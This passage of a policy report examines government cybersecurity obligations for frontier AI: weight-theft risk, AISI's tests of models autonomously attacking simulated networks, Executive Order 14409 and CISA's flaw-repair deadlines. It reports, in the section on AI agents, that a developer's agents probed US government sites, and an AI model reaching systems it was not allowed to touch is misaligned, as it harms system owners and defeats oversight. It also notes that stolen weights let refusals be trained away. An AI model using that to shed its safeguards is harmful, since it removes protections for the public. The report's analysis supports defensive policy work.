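# Government cybersecurity obligations and protections for frontier AI systems

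## Why frontier AI became a government security problem, and the legal tools in use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few private companies build them, and governments now treat the models as a matter of national security. Governments have committed to defend their own computer systems against attackers who use AI, to keep adversaries from stealing the models and the trade secrets behind them, and to work with the companies that build them. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, combined all three commitments. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China pursue similar goals with a different mix of laws and agreements.

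Frontier models are a security concern for governments because they are worth stealing and because they can be used to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. These concerns are linked, since a foreign intelligence service gains more from copying a model that is better at breaking into computers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes both in an agenda that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Some of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell the kind of security services the agenda recommends.

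### A target worth stealing

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. They hold nearly everything the developer paid for. A report on securing weights by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model costs far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them.

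Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid its developer's safeguards, many of which run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. When a customer uses a model over the internet, those servers can screen each request, block dangerous answers, keep logs and close the account. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. That training is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can train the refusals away. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

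The largest models take up terabytes of storage, so a developer can help protect them by watching for large transfers or building hardware that physically limits how fast data leaves the machine. But RAND listed 38 ways to reach the weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-in. These fall into nine groups, and defending against one group doesn't protect against the others. The methods developers use to improve their models are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these methods and notes that some can leave a company in a brief conversation. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, there is no point in guarding particular copies.

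### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the most capable operation that a system at each level should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 has also put in place everything from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some measures new at this level |
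|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work | Weights kept on servers only, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
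| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. It also said that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A few months later Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met even SL3. That judgement is two years old, so it is not reliable evidence of companies' security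 today. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

The scale is based on expert judgement rather than tests. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in government. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the levels as guidance and says it does not intend to set a compliance regime. Lawmakers who adopted the levels would have to decide how much protection the upper ones provide, which the interviewees disputed.

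### A tool that breaks into networks: Claude Mythos Preview

Theft was the older worry. In April 2026 the other role, the model as attacker, took over the discussion in Washington.

On 7 April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme to use the model defensively, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux,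 which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, though it says the maintainers of all three programs have since issued fixes. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems first. It also said it was in talks with US officials. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals through tiers of access.

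The independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

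Those exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion combines many. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network on which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

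AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, chance would produce a gap that large in the newer version's favor almost one time in five even if the two versions were equally able. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the first version never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company soon had a model with this ability.

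Mythos had two versions, which caused some confusion at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some early comparisons used an internal version whose hacking ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. Anthropic's partners received the other, much stronger version.

AISI is careful about how far it applies these results to real networks. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. It was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The tests show that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network once it had access, but not how well it would do against a bank or ministry with a competent security team watching. Many hospitals and local utilities have no such team, so this caveat offers them little reassurance.

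The pace of improvement worried officials as much as the level of capability. AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that faster trend. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six in every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit.

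### From Mythos to an executive order

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules. When Mythos appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. Bessent found an ally in the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had recently declared a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted.

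For a few weeks, a much tougher policy looked possible. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described early plans for a formal government role in vetting new models before release, and a weaker option that would let officials see models first but not block them.

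The White House eventually chose the weaker option. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports a turf clash in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The White House planned a signing ceremony with technology executives for 21 May, then cancelled it at the last minute after the president had doubts and the industry objected. CSIS compared the final text with a leaked draft and found them largely similar, except that the period of early government access to models had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the final text on 2 June without a public ceremony. One day earlier, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

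Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. CSIS thought Mythos had changed very little, since the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The administration had scrapped its predecessor's safety policy and was now asking to see models early, so Cameron is right about the politics. But the order gives developers no new duties, so CSIS's view is more accurate on the law.

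The order leaves the designation of powerful models to the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. It mentions Wiles only as one of the people whom the drafters of the process must consult. CSIS therefore goes too far in one of its criticisms, that Wiles's role in designation shows a preference for political over technical judgement.

### What each legal tool can do

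A government that wants a model tested or a network repaired can issue an order, pass a law, sign a contract or ask for voluntary cooperation. The choice determines who has to comply and what happens if they don't.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What stands behind it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president's authority over officials | The president or a successor revokes it, a court blocks it, or Congress overrides it |
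| Statute | Whomever Congress names, companies and individuals included | Regulators, lawsuits or criminal prosecution, as the text provides | Congress amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Binding Operational Directive | Civilian federal agencies | Oversight and reporting within government | The Department of Homeland Security revokes or replaces it |
| Contract | The government and the supplier that signed | Withheld payment, termination, lawsuits, exclusion from future work | It expires, the parties amend it, or one of them terminates it |
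| Voluntary agreement | In general nobody, apart from any side promise such as confidentiality | Reputation, and the prospect of compulsory rules | Either side walks away |

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can be issued quickly because it needs no vote, but it can impose new legal duties on private companies only if the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because neither authorized it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 could require reports from AI developers only because it relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act. A later president can also revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

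A statute is the only tool on the list that can impose a general duty on every developer, whether or not they sell to the government. Congress has to pass or repeal it, and both are slow, so once a statute is passed, companies can plan on it staying in force. US states can also legislate, unless federal law displaces theirs (preemption). The nearest EU equivalent is a regulation such as the AI Act, which binds companies directly in every member state.

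Binding Operational Directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, which must comply under a 2014 statute. The Department of Homeland Security issues them through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks. The directives carry no fines, but CISA checks on agencies' progress, and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, can apply pressure. They do not cover private organisations such as hospitals and banks, or National Security Systems, the separate systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work.

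Contracts can go further than a president's order, because a supplier can agree to almost any lawful security condition in return for the money. However, a company that does not want the business can refuse the terms. The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, even when the supplier is not at fault, and it can refuse to buy from the company again. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows how much power the government has as a buyer and how quickly its position can change. Within about two months, Axios reported, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies work around the designation and take on Anthropic's new models.

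Voluntary agreements are the easiest to make and to break, but they can work for a time. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios in May 2026 that the companies wanted to cooperate, partly because cooperation might head off harsher measures. Such an agreement weakens if companies stop expecting those measures, so a government that rules out compulsory measures in advance gives up some of its leverage.

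From October 2023 to June 2026, US policy relied heavily on the legal tools that are easiest to undo. The entries for July 2025 to March 2026 are based on the White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, except where another source is cited.

- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safety evaluations and reporting for powerful models.
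- **January 2025:** Trump revokes it.
- **July 2025:** Trump releases an AI Action Plan and signs an order that bars federal agencies from using AI models with what he regards as ideological bias.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against differing state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law.
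- **March 2026:** The White House publishes a National Cyber Strategy and a framework for federal AI legislation. At about the same time the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **5 May 2026:** The Commerce Department announces voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.

There is no new federal statute in that list.

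### The aims and outline of Executive Order 14409

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses several of these tools at once. It instructs agencies directly, calls for binding directives, invites developers into a voluntary framework and tells prosecutors to make more use of statutes that already exist. Section 1 sets out three aims:

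1. to modernise government and private computer systems and harden them against outside threats;
2. to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries;
3. to cultivate advanced AI-enabled capabilities in the United States.

The order treats collaboration with the private sector as a means to these ends, not as a separate aim. Its later sections support the second aim much less than the first. No section requires developers to guard their weights or assigns an agency to help them do so. The order does require confidentiality and intellectual-property protection for models that developers share with the government. Its criminal provision would cover a thief who used AI to break in, but not an employee who simply carried the weights out of the building.

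The operative sections, in outline:

- **Section 2, systems:** agencies get 30 days to act on the defence of military, intelligence and civilian networks and to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- **Section 3, models:** agencies get 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early government access, with no authority to create a licence.
- **Section 4, crime:** the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.
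- **Section 5, limits:** the order operates within existing law and available funds, and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

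## How governments secure their own computer systems

Executive Order 14409 gives the defence of federal computers to several bodies at once, because US law had already split the job between them.

### Who defends which systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes CISA's directives compulsory and makes the head of each agency responsible for that agency's systems. For civilian agencies, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the policy, and CISA's directives put it into practice.

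OMB also runs its own projects. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) describes several that OMB's acting federal chief information security officer was pursuing in October. One was a sprint to see how fast agencies could deal with unsupported "edge devices", the routers, firewalls and similar equipment where a network meets the internet. Their makers no longer issue fixes, so the devices stay vulnerable until the agency replaces them, which involves procurement staff as much as security staff. Another was an exercise, planned for early November, for agency security chiefs to rehearse their response to AI-enabled attacks.

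CISA has no authority over National Security Systems. The statute's definition covers systems used for intelligence, military command, control of weapons, cryptography for national security, other functions critical to military or intelligence missions, and the handling of classified information. CISA also has no authority over the remaining systems of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. For example, a Pentagon payroll system is not a National Security System because it does routine administration, but CISA still cannot issue directives for it, and the department has to defend it.

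The interagency Committee on National Security Systems sets policy for the government's most sensitive systems, known as National Security Systems. On 12 June, ten days after signing Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum re-establishing the committee. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), requires these systems to be at least as secure as other federal systems must be, and sets out the role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as their "National Manager". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it should help give National Security Systems at civilian agencies defences as strong as those of the military and the intelligence services. That is a sensible aim, since a civilian department with one small classified network is unlikely to have the NSA's expertise.

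ExecutiveGov reported that the memorandum rescinds both a 1990 directive and National Security Memorandum 8, with which President Biden had tightened the same rules in January 2022. The White House therefore exaggerates when it calls the new memorandum the first modernisation of the rules in more than 35 years.

### What section 2 requires

Four provisions of the order, as the Federal Register printed it, concern the government's own systems and the people who defend them.

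| Provision | Who must act | Due | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July 2026 | Prioritise the cyber defence of National Security Systems |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | 2 July 2026 | Prioritise the cyber defence of the department's information systems |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July 2026 | Release directives and guidance on civilian systems, AI-enabled defensive tools and wider access to security tools |
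| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office | 1 August 2026 | Expand the hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force |

Only section 2(c) calls for something an outsider could check on the due date, which is whether CISA had released a directive by 2 July. The committee and the Secretary of War must "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action consistent with the purpose of this order". Neither phrase sets a level of security, a number of systems to secure or a deadline for making them safer. A memo declaring cyber defence a priority would arguably satisfy both provisions, and section 2 does not require anyone to publish what they did. All of these duties also depend on available funds.

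The hiring provision has the same weakness, because it sets no target for how much to "expand" the Tech Force, which brings technologists from private companies into government. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* gives the White House's count of nearly 500 engineers hired. That count does not separate engineers who joined after the order from those who were already there, so it cannot show that the order expanded the program.

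Section 2(c) also asks CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA cannot do this through a binding directive, because such directives apply only to federal agencies. CISA had to act by 2 July, but the officials designing the test for which models count as "covered" had until 1 August, so CISA might have had to start easing access to covered models before anyone had defined them.

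Some vagueness is reasonable in a presidential order. The president's staff are poorly placed to set an agency's deadline for repairing a web server, while CISA has the technical knowledge and legal power to do it. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order, so it had probably started drafting the directive well before the order came out. The directive covers the defence of civilian systems, one of the three subjects in section 2(c).

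### What the 2025 orders had required

Biden's Executive Order 14144, signed on 16 January 2025, called for a pilot project on using AI for cyber defence in the energy sector. It gave the Defense Department 270 days to set up a programme that would use advanced AI models for cyber defence, and directed research agencies to prioritise research on topics such as the security of AI-written code. It also set out plans to require companies that sell software to the government to send CISA evidence that they had followed secure development practices.

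Trump's Executive Order 14306 of 6 June 2025 amended that order and removed all of these measures. It left two tasks on AI, both due by 1 November 2025. Agencies had to give academics access to existing datasets for cyber defence research, as far as confidentiality and national security allowed. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community had to include flaws in AI software in their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities.

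A year later, Order 14409 directed CISA to "establish or expand" programmes that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools. The administration was returning to a subject it had largely cut, but this time it named no project.

### How Directive 26-04 ranks a flaw

Directive 26-04 is much more concrete. Publicly known software flaws have a standard identifier, called a CVE number. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency takes each flaw on each of its machines and asks:

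1. Can someone outside the agency's network reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does a successful attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

For every vulnerability with a CVE number, CISA publishes whether it has been exploited, whether attacks on it can be automated, and how much control it gives an attacker. Each agency has to determine which of its own machines outsiders can reach.

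Each of the 16 combinations of answers has its own deadline. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) and InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* both reproduce the directive's table. Both come from companies that sell help with compliance, but their copies of the table agree on every result.

| Reachable from outside? | Attack fully automatable? | Attacker's control | Deadline if the flaw is in the catalogue | Deadline if it is not |
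|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next system upgrade |

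The deadlines are in calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday. A forensic check looks for signs that an attacker got in before the repair. "Next system upgrade" means the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild, which the agency schedules itself.

The directive replaces a simpler 2021 rule that gave agencies two weeks to repair a newer flaw in the catalogue and six months to repair an older one, whatever machine it was on. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for finding such flaws, reports that when CISA tried the new model at one large civilian agency, only 1% of the flaws on the agency's machines needed repair within three days, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That supports CISA's case that the directive concentrates effort where it matters. But this is an initial analysis of a single agency, and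 an agency with many old public websites might get a very different result.

Three days is still very fast by ordinary standards. Tenable cites data from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair was 43 days.

### An invented flaw under the rule

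Suppose that in January 2027 a researcher reports a flaw in a program that converts uploaded documents into PDFs. An imaginary agency, the Bureau of Permits, runs the program on two machines. One hosts a public website where people submit applications, and the other is an archive server that only staff can reach. The flaw gives an attacker total control of the machine, but the attack takes manual work on each target, and CISA has no evidence that anyone has used it.

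The bureau has 14 days to repair the flaw in the website because outsiders can reach the site. The bureau can leave the same flaw in the archive server until the next major upgrade.

A week later, CISA learns that criminals are using the flaw and adds it to the catalogue. The bureau now has three days to repair the website and must check whether someone has already broken in. It has 14 days to repair the archive server. If someone then publishes a tool that automates the whole attack, and CISA changes its answer on whether the attack can be automated, the bureau must also repair the archive server within three days and run a forensic check on it.

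CISA's implementation guidance recommends a timetable for that check, starting when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises it:

- **Within 2 hours:** the bureau works out whether the flaw calls for a check, activates its response team and sets up communications that do not run over equipment the attacker may control.
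- **2 to 24 hours:** staff copy the evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, such as the contents of its memory, and then install the repair.
- **6 to 24 hours:** they begin to contain the affected machines, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the attacker.
- **24 to 48 hours:** they look for stolen data, hidden ways back in and movement to other machines.
- **48 to 72 hours:** they write a report with a timeline and recommended next steps.

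Saving the evidence before installing the repair matters, because the repair may require a restart that wipes the memory.

The bureau could also take the website off the internet. Inside Privacy notes that this can change the deadline. Under the table, the website would then be treated like the archive server, and the bureau would have 14 days instead of three. Read literally, the table would also no longer require a forensic check, but a careful agency would still do one, because criminals may have got in while the site was online.

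### Deadlines, checks and outside suppliers

Agencies had to have suitable policies in place by 7 August 2026, and the repair deadlines apply from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. CISA can act faster when it sees an attack under way. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported one such order on Tuesday 27 October. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

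CISA checks compliance partly from the outside. Its bulletin announcing the directive (CISA (2026)) says that agencies must keep letting its Cyber Hygiene service scan their systems, confirm their public addresses and domain names every quarter, and label every machine that outsiders can reach. For the rest, CISA relies on what agencies report. According to InfusionPoints, agencies report automatically where possible, through a dashboard that collects security data from their networks. SecurityWeek adds that agencies must give CISA their policies on request.

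An outside scan could detect a vulnerable website that the Bureau of Permits forgot to list. It would not detect the archive server, so CISA has to rely on the bureau's own data for that. SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 directive also required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. CISA's bulletin on the new directive mentions no penalty.

Many federal systems run on equipment that belongs to private companies. Netzer writes that the directive binds certified cloud providers, but Inside Privacy is more precise: it does not apply directly to contractors unless their contract says so, and agencies must review their contracts to see what needs to change. FedRAMP is using its power over certification to the same end. It had planned to make new rules on software flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued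 the directive, FedRAMP moved the date to 7 December 2026 and said it would revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the rules after 7 March 2027. For a cloud company with government customers, that is a stronger threat than anything the directive holds over an agency. (Contract terms for AI suppliers are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### Where AI strains the rule

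CISA cites AI as a reason for the directive because attackers may use AI to attack sooner after a fix is released. In response, the directive mainly sets shorter deadlines for fixing the most dangerous flaws. Its longer deadlines depend on an assumption that AI may undermine.

The deadlines rest on the assumption that many attacks cannot be automated. In six of the eight cases in the table where the answer on automation is "no", changing it to "yes" would shorten the deadline. The option to wait for an upgrade would disappear, because it exists only for attacks that still need a human. CISA's trial agency could leave 60% of flaws alone, and CISA must have judged that attackers could not fully automate attacks on any of them. If models such as Mythos make automation routine, all of those flaws would get a 60-day deadline, and the agency's workload would grow.

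FedRAMP requires cloud providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. CISA judges each flaw separately, which keeps the workload manageable, but FedRAMP's approach looks safer while AI models are improving this quickly.

The table also ranks flaws one at a time, but an attacker can combine them, as Mythos did in Linux. If each flaw in such a chain gives only partial control of an internal server, the agency may put off repairing all of them. Their priority would rise only after CISA learned of real attacks and added the flaws to the catalogue.

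A third problem is that agencies cannot rank flaws nobody has reported, and Mythos showed that many such flaws remain. The directive becomes useful once a flaw has a CVE number, but others are responsible for finding the flaw and developing a fix, including Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that grew out of section 2(d) of the order.

Agencies therefore also need to limit the damage when an attacker gets in. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, Gary Barlet, a former federal chief information officer, says agencies should prioritize keeping one break-in from disrupting a whole mission, for instance by dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely. Barlet works for Illumio, which sells products for this purpose, but he is right that fixing flaws faster cannot by itself stop an attacker who uses an unknown flaw or a stolen password.

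### How the EU and the UK protect their own systems

European rules set fewer deadlines for fixing individual flaws and more duties for management. Regulation 2023/2841 covers the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. By April 2025 each had to have a framework for managing cyber risk. It then had to assess the maturity of its security, put suitable measures in place and, by January 2026, adopt a cybersecurity plan. After a significant incident, it must send CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An oversight board can issue warnings, recommend audits and, in serious cases, recommend that others temporarily stop sending data to the institution.

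The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by October 2024, sets similar duties for national governments. It covers central government bodies of any size and regional ones whose failure could seriously disrupt important services. Each country decides whether to include local authorities. The directive excludes bodies that work mainly on defence, national security or law enforcement. Covered bodies must, among other measures, handle software flaws, back up data, secure their supply chains and train staff. Each country can choose whether its public bodies face fines.

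Neither law sets a deadline for administrations to repair a known flaw, so an EU body could have a well-run risk process and still take six weeks over a repair that a US agency must finish in three days. But the EU rules make senior managers answerable for security as a whole, including backups and staff training. Directive 26-04 does not address backups or training, so the Bureau of Permits could meet every deadline and still have no tested backup.

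The United Kingdom has relied more on targets than on law to secure its departments' systems. Its 2022 strategy aimed to make every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that reviewers had found serious gaps in 58 critical government IT systems and that departments were running at least 228 outdated ones. A year later, the Government Cyber Action Plan conceded that the 2030 target could not be met. It promised more than £210 million and a central unit to set priorities and hold departments to account. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, puts new duties on data centres and IT service companies but not on central government. The government says it will hold departments to equivalent standards through policy, which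 it can relax far more easily than a statute.

### Whether CISA can do the work

The US system depends heavily on CISA, which has to answer three of the directive's four questions for every known flaw. CISA has lost many of the people who could help with this work, and if better models find more flaws, it will have more to judge and less time to do it.

IBTimes UK, drawing on earlier reports by Axios and Nextgov, says that roughly 1,000 people left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term, nearly a third of its workforce. They included almost all of its senior officials. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

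The administration has since begun to rebuild CISA's workforce. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance. The White House later announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months. Even if they all arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will still have about 400 fewer people than before the cuts, and its job will be harder. The new staff will also need time to learn what the experienced staff they replace knew.

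CISA's proposed budget also does not look like one for an agency taking on a major new task. The Senate's proposal for fiscal 2027 would give CISA about $2.68 billion, down from the roughly $2.87 billion Congress provided for fiscal 2024, a cut even before inflation. Congress may well choose a different figure.

CISA's new strategy, released on 26 October 2026, prioritizes the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage and starts a review of the agency's services within 60 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), the strategy does not say which services will get fewer resources. Small operators that rely on CISA's free help, to whom section 2(c) promised better access to tools, have the most reason to worry.

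Federal agencies also run operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies. In *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, Starks (2026) reports that government auditors found agencies had not carried out security steps already mandatory for these systems. A coalition wants CISA to issue a separate binding directive. That would bring attention and a deadline, but agencies that missed the existing requirements may miss the new ones too unless they get funding for the work.

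### When AI agents reach government systems

In 2026 the risk to government systems also came from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours. The disclosure alone does not show that the agents got into any US system.

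The agents in the US case belonged to an American company that cooperates with the government on security, whereas Order 14409 describes the threat as adversaries and criminals. Section 2 places duties only on the agencies that own the systems, not on the developer whose agents search for them.

Directive 26-04 would help with part of this problem. An agency that knows which of its machines outsiders can reach, and repairs the worst flaws on them within three days, leaves fewer flaws for an agent to find. The directive would do much less against an agent that guessed a weak password or found private records on a page left open by mistake, since neither weakness has a CVE number.

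## Coordinating the discovery and repair of software flaws

Directive 26-04 applies only once a flaw has a CVE number. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, convince the software's maker that it is real and wait for a fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than getting them confirmed and fixed.

### More reports than people can handle

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVE entries in 2026, up from the 59,000 it predicted in February, according to GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*. The forecast covers only flaws that reach the public list, so it excludes reports that no one has read yet.

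Repairs are much slower. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, founder Katie Moussouris writes that of nearly 1,600 valid reports Anthropic made to software makers, only 97 had led to a fix. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, notes that Anthropic had stopped updating its public dashboard in May, so the true number may be higher, but even several times as many fixes would leave most of the flaws open.

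Much of the effort is also wasted. If three companies use similar AI models to search the same popular program, they may all pay to find the same flaw. The program's maintainer then gets three differently worded reports and has to work out that they describe one problem. A fourth report may describe a flaw that doesn't exist, and it can take as long to check as a real one.

Many of these maintainers are volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. They told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated reports were overwhelming them, and that some were startlingly accurate. Accurate reports take more work than bad ones because maintainers can't discard them. Flaws in open-source software can have wide consequences. Hadas Gold's CNN article *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* cites a 2021 bug in one open-source program that left hundreds of millions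 of devices open to attack.

Attackers can exploit flaws before this queue clears. The security company Mandiant reported in March that, on average, patches arrived seven days after attackers had a way to exploit the flaw.

### What sections 2(d) and 2(e) require

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary until 2 July 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer to join. He had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, as well as the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

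1. to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, so that participants don't all search the same software;
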